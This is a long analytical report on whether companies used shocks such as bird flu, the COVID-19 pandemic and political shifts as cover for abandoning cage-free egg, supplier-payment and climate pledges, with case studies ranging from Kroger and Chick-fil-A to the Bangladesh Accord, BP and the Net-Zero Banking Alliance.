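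The 2025 figures are USDA data quoted in Farm Action's *How USDA's Egg Prices Data Exposes the Pitfalls of Corporatized Production* (2025), and the 2026 figures come directly from USDA. Of the 15.2 million hens lost in the 2026 period, 85% had lived in cages.

These percentages depend heavily on which farms the virus reaches, because a single outbreak can wipe out more than a million hens. In early February 2026, after only three outbreaks, cage-free hens made up about half of the losses, according to High Plains Journal's *HPAI continues to affect turkey and egg production* (2026). Seven weeks and 20 outbreaks later, their share was 15%. Depending on the month chosen, the figures can support a claim that cage-free farms are especially vulnerable or especially safe.

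The companies' case looks better in the yearly flock figures. In 2022 the cage-free flock shrank by 4.6% and the caged flock by 3.5%. In 2024 the number of hens in barns and aviaries fell by 13%. These are the cheapest cage-free housing and the kind a discount retailer needs most. More expensive free-range and pasture-raised flocks grew that year, and some of the change may be farms switching labels. Still, a buyer looking for 12 million dozen cheap cage-free eggs at the end of 2024 would have struggled to find them. The Humane League concedes in *The 2025 Eggsposé* (2025) that bird flu brought unexpected setbacks, though it then calls the disease a convenient excuse.

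The campaigners' main evidence against a shortage is a survey of the 40 largest American egg producers, published in January 2025. About 49% expected no shortage of cage-free eggs that year or the next, and 48% expected only brief ones. Bollard and Buckland conclude that supply was no obstacle. But full compliance with the pledges would have required about twice as many non-organic cage-free hens as the country had, so producers who expected no shortage must have been assuming that many of their customers would break their pledges.

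Each side is partly right. If every company had tried to buy its promised eggs in December 2025, there would not have been enough. But the companies that complained of the shortage had helped cause it by ordering too late. Any one of them could have signed contracts years earlier, and farmers would probably have built the barns. The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) notes that egg producers stopped reporting plans for new caged farms in 2021, and by 2025 they had record profits to invest.

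### Affordability, demand and the state bans

Target defended its decision partly by citing the needs of poorer customers. It said that cage-free eggs are "significantly more expensive" and that more than a dozen states do not let women and young children on the federal WIC food programme buy them with their benefits.

The WIC rule is a good reason to keep some caged eggs on the shelf, but only in those states, and it is unrelated to bird flu.

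The price difference is also real, but supermarkets create much of it. In June 2025, the cheapest cage-free eggs at a Chicago Target cost $4.69 a dozen and the cheapest caged eggs cost $2.99, a gap of $1.70. Bollard and Buckland put the difference in production cost at 19 cents a dozen. A family that buys a dozen eggs a week would pay about $88 more a year for cage-free eggs at the Target prices, but only about $10 more if the price gap matched the difference in production cost.

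Target was selling cage-free eggs for $2.99 a short drive away in Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs. Bollard found that every other chain he checked also charged a premium for cage-free eggs only where caged eggs were on sale, ranging from $1 at Kroger to $2.50 at Publix.

His explanation is that supermarkets use cage-free eggs to charge more to shoppers who care about hens. If the law bans caged eggs, cage-free eggs become the basic option, and organic or pasture-raised eggs replace them as the premium product.

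Wholesale prices are a fairer test than production costs, which are not what supermarkets pay. USDA publishes one wholesale price for eggs that are legal to sell in California, which must be cage-free, and another for ordinary eggs nationally. Over the six weeks to 27 March 2026, the California price averaged about $1.00 a dozen and the national price about $0.91. In the same weeks, supermarkets advertised cage-free eggs at an average of $2.43 a dozen and caged eggs at $1.54. The gap was about 8 cents at wholesale and 89 cents in the shops.

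Part of this is probably due to cheap caged eggs rather than expensive cage-free ones. In the last of those weeks, just before Easter, supermarkets advertised caged eggs at $1.28, while the wholesale price for cartons delivered to shops in New York was $1.42. The supermarkets seem to have been selling caged eggs at a loss to attract customers. Whichever explanation matters more, a supermarket that sets the price gap itself can't credibly blame that gap for breaking its pledge.

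This evidence is limited because Bollard took his prices after the peak and the USDA figures come from a period of plentiful eggs. In a severe shortage, a state with a ban can't replace the lost supply with caged eggs from elsewhere, so its shoppers probably do pay more. California's flocks suffered badly in early 2025, and the state had to bring in more eggs from other states. Under pressure from the shortage, Nevada's governor delayed the state's ban by 120 days, and Arizona's governor delayed that state's ban by seven years. Arizona's delay fails the same test as a company's would, because egg shortages don't last that long.

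The bans have also made some companies' records look better than they are. Walmart, Kroger, Target and Subway all appeared to be at least 25% cage-free in 2025, but Bollard and Buckland think this may be mainly because some states require it. By January 2026, ten states had banned the sale of caged eggs, according to The Takeout's *Chick-Fil-A Swore To Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* (2026). A company could therefore keep raising its national percentage for years just by complying with state laws.

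That leaves weak demand, which is Kroger's excuse. The evidence on what shoppers want is mixed. In one poll of more than 1,200 Target customers, 82% said hens should live in open barns without cages, but 66% misread the labels on cage-free cartons or weren't sure about them. Another survey found that price mattered most to egg buyers. Kroger is probably right that many of its customers will pick the cheapest carton.

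Kroger knew that demand for cage-free eggs was slow when it made its pledge. At the time, about seven in eight American hens lived in cages, and Kroger promised to stop selling their eggs by 2025, regardless of what customers preferred. Slow demand would be a fair excuse if Kroger had promised only to offer cage-free eggs and see how they sold.

### Did the lapse end when the outbreak eased?

Bird flu continued in 2026 but was much less severe. It affected 17.6 million laying hens in the first three months of the year, down from 32.8 million in the same months of 2025. Hatcheries had raised extra young hens in case of another bad spring, and by April there were so many eggs that exporters were looking for buyers abroad. A replacement hen takes about six months to start laying, so a company whose only problem was the outbreak of early 2025 should have recovered by the spring of 2026. The cage-free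 flock grew by 16% in the year to March.

Kroger was still not cage-free in July 2026, when Humane World for Animals published *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. In November, Animal Equality was urging supporters to write to one of Kroger's executives (*Kroger's reputation is on Keith's watch*, 2026).

Chick-fil-A's statement has held up less well. Fox News found it on the company's website in 2026. In it, the company still blamed the effect of bird flu "over the past several months", though it had been giving much the same explanation since at least June 2025. The company gave no percentage or new date, and declined to add anything. Its deadline is the end of December 2026, so it has not missed it yet. But it has published no record of progress, its closest competitors have finished switching to cage-free eggs, and the shock it blames has largely passed. On the evidence available,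 this is the clearest use of bird flu as cover among the large American chains.

When bird flu kills mostly caged hens, caged eggs become scarce and the price gap between them and cage-free eggs narrows. In August 2024 the gap was 26 cents on advertised eggs. When the flocks recover, caged eggs become very cheap again and the gap widens. A supermarket can therefore blame short supply during an outbreak and weak demand after it. Both claims may be accurate when the company makes them, but if each one excuses a delay, the company will never have to keep its pledge.

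### Did the company set a new date and keep reporting?

A new deadline mainly helps outsiders judge whether the company still means to keep its promise. It doesn't prove that the company couldn't have met the old one.

Unlike most of the others, Ahold Delhaize set a new date. But it delayed its deadline by seven years, which is more than half the time it originally had. A flock recovers in about a year, so an outbreak could account for at most a small part of that delay.

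Target reported its progress in detail and said it would continue, but its 2024 announcement gave no new deadline. Albertsons, another supermarket chain, and the hotel group Marriott kept publishing percentages while quietly removing the promise to reach 100%. Subway left its promise in place but published no progress. Its approach is the hardest to test because it offers no excuse and no figure to check one against.

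Reporting progress on a cage-free pledge costs almost nothing compared with replacing a supply chain, and bird flu doesn't prevent it. A company that chooses to stop reporting during an outbreak therefore can't blame the outbreak.

### How 92% of pledges succeeded

The campaigners' own figure seems to contradict all of this. In October 2025, the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups that the Humane League founded in 2016, reported that companies had fulfilled 92% of cage-free pledges (Open Wing Alliance, 2025). It published the figure under a headline about most global companies reaching their "2025" goals.

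The headline was misleading. The 92% covers only pledges with deadlines in 2024 or earlier, a group of 1,147 companies, as Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* explains. It excludes the pledges due at the end of 2025, which outnumber those from all earlier years combined. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* puts the number due in 2025 at over 1,000. The companies that chose early deadlines were probably those that expected an easy switch.

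The figure is also worldwide. Europe, where cage-free eggs were already common, had a rate of 96%, while North America, where the large American failures of 2025 occurred, had the lowest rate of any region, at 77%.

*Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) also counts pledges fulfilled late. It measures fulfillment as of July 2025, so a company that was due to finish in 2022 but finished in June 2025 counts as having fulfilled its pledge. The previous year's rate of 89% used an April cut-off, so companies had three extra months in the newer count. Betts, who had presented the result on an online forum, told a reader who raised this that the rate would have risen even with the old cut-off.

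The same reader objected, more importantly, that the alliance counts companies rather than eggs, so a small hotel chain counts as much as Walmart. If nine companies that each use a million eggs keep their pledges and a tenth that uses 91 million does not, 90% of the companies have succeeded but only 9% of the eggs are cage-free.

In the United States, hen numbers put a rough upper limit on the share of pledged eggs that companies could have bought. The pledges required 221.4 million non-organic cage-free hens, and the country had 126.9 million in July 2026. Even if companies with pledges had bought every egg from those hens, they would have had 57% of what they promised to buy. The true share is lower because shops without pledges also sell cage-free eggs, especially in states with bans.

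Bollard and Buckland report that by June 2025, over 1,400 of the roughly 2,700 companies with pledges worldwide had fulfilled them, or about 52%. Because that count includes pledges that were not yet due, it understates how well companies kept their promises, while the 92% figure overstates it.

### The count in late 2026

Most big food manufacturers have met their cage-free pledges in the United States. The Humane League's 2026 review of the sector lists Danone, Hain Celestial, Hershey and Campbell's as finished. It lists Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods and HP Hood as having removed their policies and stopped reporting. The three companies dropped their egg pledges much as others dropped emissions targets from their climate disclosures, and they did not cite bird flu as a reason.

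The worldwide pledges are further from being met. In November 2026, campaigners listed ten multinationals that had promised to be cage-free everywhere by 2025 but had not confirmed that they were in Asia. The campaigners' figures, published in LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), come from the companies' own reports.

| Company | Europe or North America | Asia | What became of the pledge |
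|---|---|---|---|
| Unilever | 100% | 7% in Asia and Oceania (2023) | Will end its global commitment |
| IHG Hotels | 99.2% of US hotels | 0% of hotels in Greater China | No target date in its 2025 reporting |
| Marriott | 90.8% of egg spending at managed US hotels | 59.1% at managed hotels in Greater China | Not confirmed as met in Asia |
| Aramark | 77% of US eggs | No figure | No date in its latest update |
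| Sodexo | – | – | Extended to as late as 2035 in some countries |

Kraft Heinz issued a new policy in September 2026 that promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Elsewhere it will "continue to monitor" availability and cost. Inspire Brands, which owns Dunkin' and Arby's, no longer states its global goal on its website. On its campaign page *Tell Corporate Execs*, The Humane League also accuses Aldi Süd, Norwegian Cruise Line and Wyndham, among others, of abandoning their pledges.

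American bird flu has little bearing on eggs in Shanghai or Bangkok, but these companies can reasonably point to supply problems. Food Ingredients First's *Global investigation reveals systemic failures in corporate cage-free commitments* cites an industry report that lists cost, availability and traceability as the main obstacles in Asia, the Middle East and South America. Comparison with peers is again the quickest check. Hilton reports that its managed hotels buy only cage-free eggs in the Philippines and more than 95% cage-free in Malaysia and Thailand. Accor reports that 80% of its hotels in Thailand and 91% in South Korea offer only cage-free eggs. A hotel group that is far behind in those countries needs a better explanation than a lack of cage-free eggs. The excuse may still be valid in mainland China, where neither Hilton's nor Accor's figures settle whether supply is adequate.

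## Supplier codes and the Bangladesh Accord during the pandemic

A clothing brand that publishes a code of conduct for its suppliers is mostly promising that other companies will behave well, whereas a company that promises cage-free eggs has to change what it buys. In March 2020, when the pandemic closed clothes shops across Europe and North America, many brands refused to pay factories for clothes they had already ordered, and the factories sent workers home without wages.

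### What a supplier code promises

A supplier code lists the standards a brand requires of the factories that make its goods. A typical code bans child labour and forced labour, and requires legal wages, limits on working hours, safe buildings and respect for unions. The factory accepts the code to get orders. It also lets in auditors and usually pays for any changes they demand. If it fails to meet the code, the brand can take its orders elsewhere.

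Codes rarely cover what the brand will pay, how late it may change an order, or what it owes workers when it stops buying, though all three affect whether a factory can afford to comply. *Leveraging Desperation* (Anner, 2020) reports one supplier's complaint that buyers check the factory's compliance but "there is no due diligence on buyers' activities". Mark Anner was then director of the Center for Global Workers' Rights at Penn State University, and his surveys are the main evidence on how brands treated factories in 2020.

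Some brands do make promises about their own conduct. Many have "responsible exit" policies, which commit them to limiting the harm to workers when they leave a factory. Others have adopted the UN Guiding Principles, a standard for how companies should prevent and repair harm to people. One American lawsuit concerned a clothing retailer that had cancelled orders because it suspected forced labour in the supply chain of its supplier's parent company. The Responsible Contracting Project, which works on fairer supply contracts, argued in a brief that the retailer had to treat cancellation as a last resort because it had written the Guiding Principles into its own policy and contract.

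The relevant pledges in 2020 were brands' exit policies and their broader promises about workers' welfare. Paying for an order is a contractual duty rather than a pledge, but a factory could hardly keep those promises on a brand's behalf without being paid.

### Force majeure

A force majeure clause excuses a party from performing a contract when an extraordinary event outside its control, such as a war or a flood, prevents it from doing so. This exit clause appears in the purchase contract rather than the supplier code. According to the law firm Reed Smith, contracts differ greatly in which events they cover, as do courts in how they interpret them.

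A force majeure clause generally applies only when an event prevents a party from performing the contract, not when it merely makes the deal a bad one. A factory closed by its government has a good reason not to deliver. A brand with closed shops can still pay its suppliers if it has the money, so its claim is much weaker. In *Garment supply chains in intensive care?*, Ajder and colleagues (2020) call the brands' use of the clause "often questionable", though they accept that its validity depends on the contract and the country.

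Many brands didn't need to use the pandemic as a legal defence for cancelling orders. The department store chain Kohl's, for example, had a clause in its purchase orders that let it cancel at any time and for any reason. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Updates and Analysis* (2021), a log kept by an American labour monitoring group, compares the chain's cancellations to robbery but concludes that they were probably legal. Kohl's therefore needed the pandemic only to explain its cancellations. *Force Majeure or Farce Majeure?* (Nova and Hensler, 2020) argues that one-sided contracts and suppliers' inability to enforce their rights mattered more than any valid legal defence. Nova and Hensler both work for the consortium, which was campaigning for payment at the time.

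### Spring 2020 in Bangladesh

A clothing factory buys the fabric, pays the workers, ships the goods and then waits to be paid. Before the pandemic, that wait averaged 43 days. A brand that cancels late leaves the factory with those costs and with clothes that carry the brand's label.

The pandemic's economic effects reached Bangladesh, the world's second-largest garment exporter, before Western shops closed. In January, China locked down Wuhan and other cities, and fabric shipments slowed. Buyers then began to pay late. By mid-March, governments were closing shops and buyers were cancelling orders, including orders for clothes that were ready to ship.

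*Abandoned?* (Anner 2020) reports the results of an online survey completed by 316 of Bangladesh's roughly 2,000 suppliers between 21 and 25 March. Of the respondents, 93% had received materials from China late, and 53% of those said that buyers had then penalised them for their own late deliveries. A few weeks later, many of the brands that had not accepted the pandemic as an excuse from suppliers were using it as an excuse themselves.

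| What suppliers reported | Share of those answering |
|---|---|
| Lost more than a quarter of orders in progress | 51.6% |
| Lost more than half of orders in progress | 28.2% |
| Buyers refused to pay for fabric already bought | 72.1% |
| Buyers refused to pay for cutting and sewing | 91.3% |
| Buyers gave no help with pay for furloughed workers | 98.1% |
| Could not give furloughed workers any income | 72.4% |
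| Could not give dismissed workers severance pay | 80.4% |
| Had shut down most or all operations | 57.9% |

Anner writes in his summary that more than half of suppliers had the bulk of their orders cancelled, but that count includes every supplier that lost more than a quarter of its orders. He also writes that "91.3% of buyers" refused to pay production costs, but the figure is a share of suppliers' answers, so one big brand could account for many of them. The margin of error is about five percentage points only if the sample is random, and suppliers who had lost the most may have been the most eager to respond. The survey also took place during the industry's worst week.

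At least 1,931 brands had delayed, suspended or cancelled orders worth about \$3.7 billion, according to exporters' association data cited by Islam and Preetha in the Bangladeshi newspaper *The Daily Star*. The British department store Debenhams was asking 40 suppliers for a 90% discount. More than a million Bangladeshi garment workers had lost their jobs or been sent home by late March.

### Lockdowns or cancellations

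Brands could fairly point out that many factories had closed too. Anner, Nova and Foxvog (2020) used customs data in *Unpaid Billions* to test how much these closures mattered. American clothing imports from April to June 2020 were worth 49% less than a year earlier. An order takes 86 days on average from placement to shipping, so brands had placed most of the orders due in those months before their shops closed. A drop in new orders therefore can't explain the fall.

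The study compared countries that had closed their factories with countries that had not, to separate the effects of cancelled orders from those of lockdowns. The percentages below are calculated from its monthly figures.

| Exporter | Lockdown | Fall in clothing exports to the US, April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras | Strict | 84% |
| India | Strict | 64% |
| Nicaragua | None or weak | 50% |
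| Bangladesh | Short, with most garment production exempt | 47% |
| Vietnam | None or weak | 27% |

Anner and colleagues describe export losses as "somewhat larger" under strict lockdowns and conclude that lockdowns can't explain most of the drop. This understates the lockdowns' effect, since Honduras lost three times as large a share of its exports as Vietnam. But Vietnam still lost more than a quarter of its exports and Nicaragua half, and buyers' decisions are the most likely reason. In June, the average American import price per unit was also 13% lower than a year earlier, although buyers had agreed most of those prices before the pandemic. A shift towards cheaper clothes may explain part of that fall.

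The researchers estimate that buyers worldwide initially refused to pay for about \$40 billion of orders and later paid at least \$15 billion of that. Both totals are much rougher than the customs data.

### Which brands paid

The Worker Rights Consortium and Anner's centre published an online list, the *Covid-19 Tracker*, that sorted brands into two groups. To count as committed, a brand had to pay the original price for every order that was finished or in production. Unions and campaigners used the list to shame the other brands, often under the slogan "PayUp".

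By 1 April 2020, the companies that had committed included H&M, Zara's owner Inditex, and Target. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* reports that H&M had been among the brands that cancelled or postponed the most orders, so the company had changed course quickly. *Irresponsible Exit* (Sherman, 2020) records that by October, 20 other companies had joined H&M and about 19 had made no such commitment.

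| Company | What it did first | What it did later |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Cancelled some orders and took discounts on others | Agreed in July 2020 to pay in full |
| Primark | Cancelled everything | Promised about \$460 million in April 2020 and full payment by September |
| C&A | Cancelled everything, an estimated \$1.5 billion | Reinstated much of it by May 2020 and the rest in October |
| Bestseller | Cancelled up to 20% of orders and cut prices by up to 25% | Had not offered to repay the discounts by April 2021 |
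| Kohl's | Cancelled more than \$1 billion | Had made no commitment by October 2020 |

When C&A finally agreed to pay for all the orders, it said it had only put them "on hold". But the consortium had a copy of C&A's March notice to suppliers, which cancelled them. Comparing a company's later account with its earlier documents can also show whether it has changed a climate target.

Campaigners credit their pressure for these reversals, and they are probably partly right. Primark changed its position several times while under heavy criticism. Shops were also reopening between April and July, so brands had more money to pay with. But reopening alone can't have been enough, since Kohl's also reopened and did not reverse its position.

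### The brands' case

Brands said they had "no option" but to cancel orders, which was close to the truth for some of them. A chain with closed shops still owed rent and wages, held spring clothes that would soon be out of season, and didn't know how long the closures would last. Primark didn't sell online, so it had almost no revenue. Debenhams and the American chain JCPenney both entered insolvency proceedings that spring. When a company fails to pay suppliers because it has run out of money, the lapse is forced.

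The brands' record also counts in their favor. Most normally paid for what they ordered, if slowly, so unlike Walmart with its cage-free egg pledge, they had been keeping the relevant promise before the shock. The pandemic caused the cancellations, but it is still unclear whether a brand could have paid at a bearable cost.

For some companies, Asda and TJX in particular, the pandemic looks like cover when their conduct is compared with that of their peers. The supermarket chain Asda kept its stores open throughout, yet demanded discounts of 40–70% on clothes that suppliers had finished or were still making. It had far less reason to do so than H&M or Gap, whose shops were shut. TJX, which owns the discount chain T.J. Maxx, told investors that its May sales were higher than a year earlier, but still refused to pay for some finished orders. Urban Outfitters invoked force majeure after borrowing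 \$220 million to protect its cash.

Kohl's conduct is harder to judge than campaigners suggest. The company paid shareholders a \$109 million dividend about two weeks after cancelling its orders, which looks bad for a company claiming an emergency. But the dividend would have covered only about a tenth of the cancelled orders, so it shows that Kohl's could have paid for some of them, though not that it could have paid for all.

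Levi's responded better to the same shortage of cash. It delayed payments to all its suppliers, but by July 2020 it had arranged and guaranteed cheap loans for every one of them so that they could pay their workers in the meantime. A shortage of cash can justify paying late on those terms, but it is a poor reason for never paying, especially for a company that expects its shops to reopen. Ajder and colleagues similarly call the pandemic an external event but cancelling "a pure business decision".

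### After the shops reopened

A brand that cancelled orders only because it had no revenue should have paid once revenue returned. As of November 2020, 29 of 50 fashion companies had made a profit since the pandemic began, but nine of those 29 had still not committed to pay for all their orders, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *COVID-19 Action Tracker* (2020). The Danish company Bestseller had avoided a deficit and gave its suppliers part of the credit. It returned about \$13 million of government aid but not the discounts it had taken from suppliers.

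The German chain Colloseum had one of the stronger excuses for not paying suppliers, because its parent company filed for insolvency in May 2020. A new owner bought the brand in July and kept most of the shops open, so the insolvency was no longer much of an excuse by November. Suppliers were then still waiting for payment for clothes they had finished in March, and Colloseum was offering to take only half of them.

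Suppliers' accounts are bleaker than the tracker. Anner surveyed 75 suppliers in 15 countries in July and August 2020. Only 27% said that buyers had paid for more than three quarters of the cancelled orders, while 47% said buyers had paid for less than a quarter. The sample is small, and the survey took place before Primark and C&A had agreed to pay in full.

The same survey found that buyers were asking for prices 12% lower than the year before and taking 77 days to pay instead of 43. More than half of the suppliers had accepted some orders below cost. The head of Carter's, a children's clothing company, told investors that spare factory capacity in Asia would lower the company's costs for spring 2021, that it had no plan to lower its own prices, and that it expected higher margins.

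Paying lower prices on new orders doesn't break a contract. A brand could pay all its old bills, be listed favorably on the tracker, and then recover some of the money from the same factories by paying less for the next order. This is much harder to expose than a cancellation because the terms of new orders are private and a fall in demand is a normal reason for lower prices.

A larger survey covered 1,000 Bangladeshi factories from March 2020 to December 2021. More than half reported cancellations, missed or late payments, or demands for discounts, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Major high street fashion brands reportedly paying below the cost of production*. Transform Trade's *Impact of global clothing retailers' unfair practices on Bangladeshi suppliers during Covid-19* reports that 70% of brands were still paying roughly their March 2020 prices in December 2021, although materials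 had become more expensive. Several retailers denied the claims when the BBC covered the study in *Fashion brands paid Bangladesh factories less than cost*.

New lockdowns in the winter of 2020–21 tested the brands again. The consortium asked the 24 companies on its committed list whether they were still paying on time and in full. By late April 2021, all but ASOS had confirmed that they were. ASOS, an online retailer, had just bought several brands from a failed rival and was still in talks with the consortium. In January, the Dutch chain Hema had cancelled all its orders, the first major retailer the consortium had found doing so in that round. Brands had more time to prepare than in March 2020 and probably had fewer orders outstanding, so this test was easier. Still, the promises they had made in public under pressure seem to have lasted through a second shock.

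### The Bangladesh Accord

The Bangladesh Accord arose from a much worse failure of supplier codes. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Several of the factories inside made clothes for Western brands, and auditors had visited some of these factories.

Within weeks, European brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It was a contract, and it placed duties on the brands as well as the factories:

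- Brands paid for independent engineers to inspect the factories, and the Accord published the findings factory by factory.
- They had to make sure that suppliers could afford the repairs, for example through better prices or loans.
- They had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs.
- Unions could take a brand to arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the ruling.

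The unions used that last power in 2016, when they brought two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that two brands had not made their suppliers repair hazards on time and had not helped to make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled before the tribunal ruled on those claims. One agreed in January 2018 to pay \$2.3 million, most of it for repairs. The cases put pressure on the two companies, but the settlements kept their names secret, so the public could not judge them.

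Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies declined to sign the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that would not make repairs. But the companies ran it, and unions could not take member companies to arbitration because no union was a party to it.

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018 and reported that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs. The Accord reported around 90% at about that time. On repairs alone, the company-led Alliance did about as well as the Accord, which may be partly because the Accord was operating alongside it and many factories supplied members of both. The two programmes differed more in whether they were renewed. The Alliance's members let it end after its planned five years, while brands and unions in the Accord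 agreed one successor in 2017, which took effect the next year, and another in 2021.

As the existing agreement neared expiry, campaigners pressed for a new one that kept brands legally liable. On 26 August 2021, brands and unions announced the International Accord, a binding 26-month agreement (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety*, 2021). They agreed to it well into the pandemic, which any brand that wanted to leave could have used as an excuse.

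### Why the comparison is imperfect

The Accord survived the pandemic and non-binding supplier codes failed, but the Accord's binding status may not explain the difference. The Accord covers fire and building safety, while the promises broken in 2020 were about money. The pandemic made it much harder for a brand to pay for a warehouse of unsold clothes, but it did little to raise the cost of belonging to the Accord, whose fee was capped at \$500,000 a year in the original agreement. Nobody knows whether the signatories would have honoured an Accord that required them to pay out hundreds of millions of dollars while their shops were shut.

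Primark, C&A and Bestseller had all signed the Accord, and all three cancelled orders or cut prices in 2020.

The purchase contracts were also legally binding, at least those without a cancellation clause like the one Kohl's used. This did not help suppliers much, because a factory that sues its biggest customer may never get another order. None of the suppliers who reported breaches of contract in the Aberdeen survey had gone to court. A union federation doesn't depend on a brand for orders, so it can bring a case without that risk. Who can enforce a promise may therefore matter as much as whether it is binding. Anner argues in *The brutal impact of COVID-19 on garment workers* that the pandemic showed the need for binding global agreements, and the Accord is the best working example, though it covers only safety.

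### The Accord in 2026

The current International Accord took effect on 1 November 2023 for three years, with an automatic three-year extension that takes it to late 2029. By September 2026 it had 300 signatory brands, the most of any version, and together they bought about \$26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, according to the International Accord. The separate agreement for Pakistan began in 2023 and was due to end after three years, but brands and unions agreed in February 2026 to re-sign it unchanged.

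Some large companies have not signed the Accord. In December 2023, the Clean Clothes Campaign criticised IKEA and Decathlon for relying on their own audits instead, the trade publication Just Style reported.

Safety repairs are behind schedule. In Bangladesh, the RMG Sustainability Council, which factory owners, brands and unions run together, took over the inspections in June 2020. Thirteen years after Rana Plaza, hundreds of factories had still not fixed all the hazards that engineers had found, according to a notice published with the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*. The council also handles workers' complaints, and in November 2025 the Accord announced that this system would expand beyond safety to wages, overtime and severance pay. The expansion, which was on hold by February 2026, would bring the system closer to addressing the failures of 2020,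 but it would still cover what factories owe workers and not what brands owe factories.

The Bangladesh Safety Agreement, which applies the International Accord to factories in Bangladesh, expires on 31 December 2026. In April, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal. If they do not renew it, the International Accord will remain in force, but the brands' specific duties in Bangladesh, where the Accord began, will lapse.

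## What happened to climate and forest pledges when politics turned

Bird flu killed hens and the pandemic shut shops, so companies could at least argue that they lacked the eggs or the money to keep their promises. A political shock usually leaves companies able to keep their pledges but changes what they gain or lose by doing so. After an election or an invasion, an oil company can still pump less oil, and a grain trader can still refuse soy from cleared forest.

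An external shock can make it more profitable for a company to break its pledge, as a war does for an oil company when it raises the price of oil. A shock can also remove a penalty that the company expected. Many companies probably set climate targets because they expected governments to force them to cut emissions soon anyway. That became less likely when the United States abandoned its national net-zero target and the European Union weakened or delayed two laws on corporate climate accountability, as Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025) describe in *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*. Finally, after a shock, companies that keep their pledges may face lawsuits, higher taxes or lost government business, and only this kind of pressure can come close to forcing a company to drop its pledge.

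Political excuses are also harder to test, because nobody knows when a hostile government will leave office and a company can keep blaming it indefinitely. Companies can also lobby for the political change they later cite as an excuse, whereas egg buyers had no such influence over bird flu.

### BP's promise to produce less oil

In 2020 the oil company BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030 while rapidly expanding renewable energy. It lowered the target to 25% in 2023, then replaced it in February 2025 with a plan to increase output slightly, according to Business Recorder's *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift*. Fortune (2025) reported that BP also lowered its 2030 target for cutting carbon emissions from 35–40% to 20–30%.

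The barrel figures for 2023 and 2025 below come from Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025), and the 2020 figure is calculated from them.

| Date of promise | Change in output by 2030, from 2019 | Barrels a day in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40% cut | About 1.6 million |
| 2023 | 25% cut | 2 million |
| 2025 | No cut promised | 2.3–2.5 million |

BP produced 2.36 million barrels a day in 2024, about 12% less than the 2019 level these figures imply. Steady progress toward the original 40% cut would have required an 18% fall by then, while the weaker 25% target would have required 11%. BP was behind on the original target but roughly on schedule for the weaker one when it abandoned the latter. Part of the fall came from selling oil fields, such as those in Alaska in 2020, which new owners can keep pumping.

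Some coverage exaggerated BP's 2025 reversal. The trade publication Riviera reported a roughly 60% increase in production by 2030, but BP's new range runs from 3% below its 2024 output to 6% above it. BP replaced its promise of a large cut with a plan to keep production almost flat.

### Security or profit

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, oil and gas prices jumped and European governments looked for other suppliers. BP weakened its target a year later, just after reporting a record profit of about \$28 billion. It argued that the world needed secure and affordable energy as well as cleaner energy.

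The security argument has some merit, because Europe needed fuel from somewhere other than Russia, and closing fields during a shortage raises prices for everyone. But wind and solar farms also reduce a country's dependence on imported fuel. If a company cuts its spending on them when oil pays better, that suggests it cares more about profit than security.

BP's plans were consistent with both motives in 2023, when it promised to spend up to \$8 billion extra by 2030 on low-carbon businesses and the same on oil and gas. Its 2025 plans were consistent only with profit. BP cut planned investment in renewable energy by more than \$5 billion a year and raised oil and gas spending to \$10 billion a year, according to Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025). BP had been doing worse than Shell and Exxon, and the activist investor Elliott had built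 a 5% stake in the company. In its announcement, *Growing shareholder value* (2025), BP gave cash flow and returns as its aims.

Murray Auchincloss, who became chief executive after BP dismissed Looney over his personal conduct, told investors the company had gone "too far, too fast". He also mentioned economic and geopolitical conditions, but he didn't need them as an excuse because he was openly promising higher returns.

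The war therefore gave BP some cover in 2023 but very little in 2025. A company with record profits could have afforded to keep shrinking slowly. BP can reply that its investors would not have accepted this, and a shareholder with 5% can certainly put pressure on a chief executive. But BP had promised in 2020 to sell less of a profitable product, and it must have known that investors might object if the price of oil rose.

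### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Unlike BP, which could change its plans alone, banks had made their main climate promise together, through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Forty-three banks founded the alliance in April 2021 with United Nations support. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, with interim targets consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

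American politicians began attacking the alliance well before the 2024 election. In October 2022, Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their membership. Critics argued that banks that jointly agreed to lend less to fossil fuel companies could be breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from conspiring to restrict trade. In November 2024, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidency again, Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers, making a similar antitrust argument about coal.

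Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley followed over the next four weeks, and JPMorgan Chase left on 7 January 2025, before Trump took office. Canada's largest banks left soon afterwards. By September 2025, Straub and colleagues had counted a dozen North American banks that had left, plus HSBC and Barclays.

In April 2025, the remaining members tried to save the alliance by voting to drop the requirement to align their lending with the 1.5°C limit. More banks left anyway. The alliance suspended its work in August, and its members voted to close it in October. Its guidance on setting targets stayed available to any bank.

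The antitrust threat was real, but the American banks had faced it for two years before they left the alliance. When they left, no court had ruled against the alliance, and the new administration had not yet acted. The banks were acting on a guess, possibly a good one, about what the administration would do.

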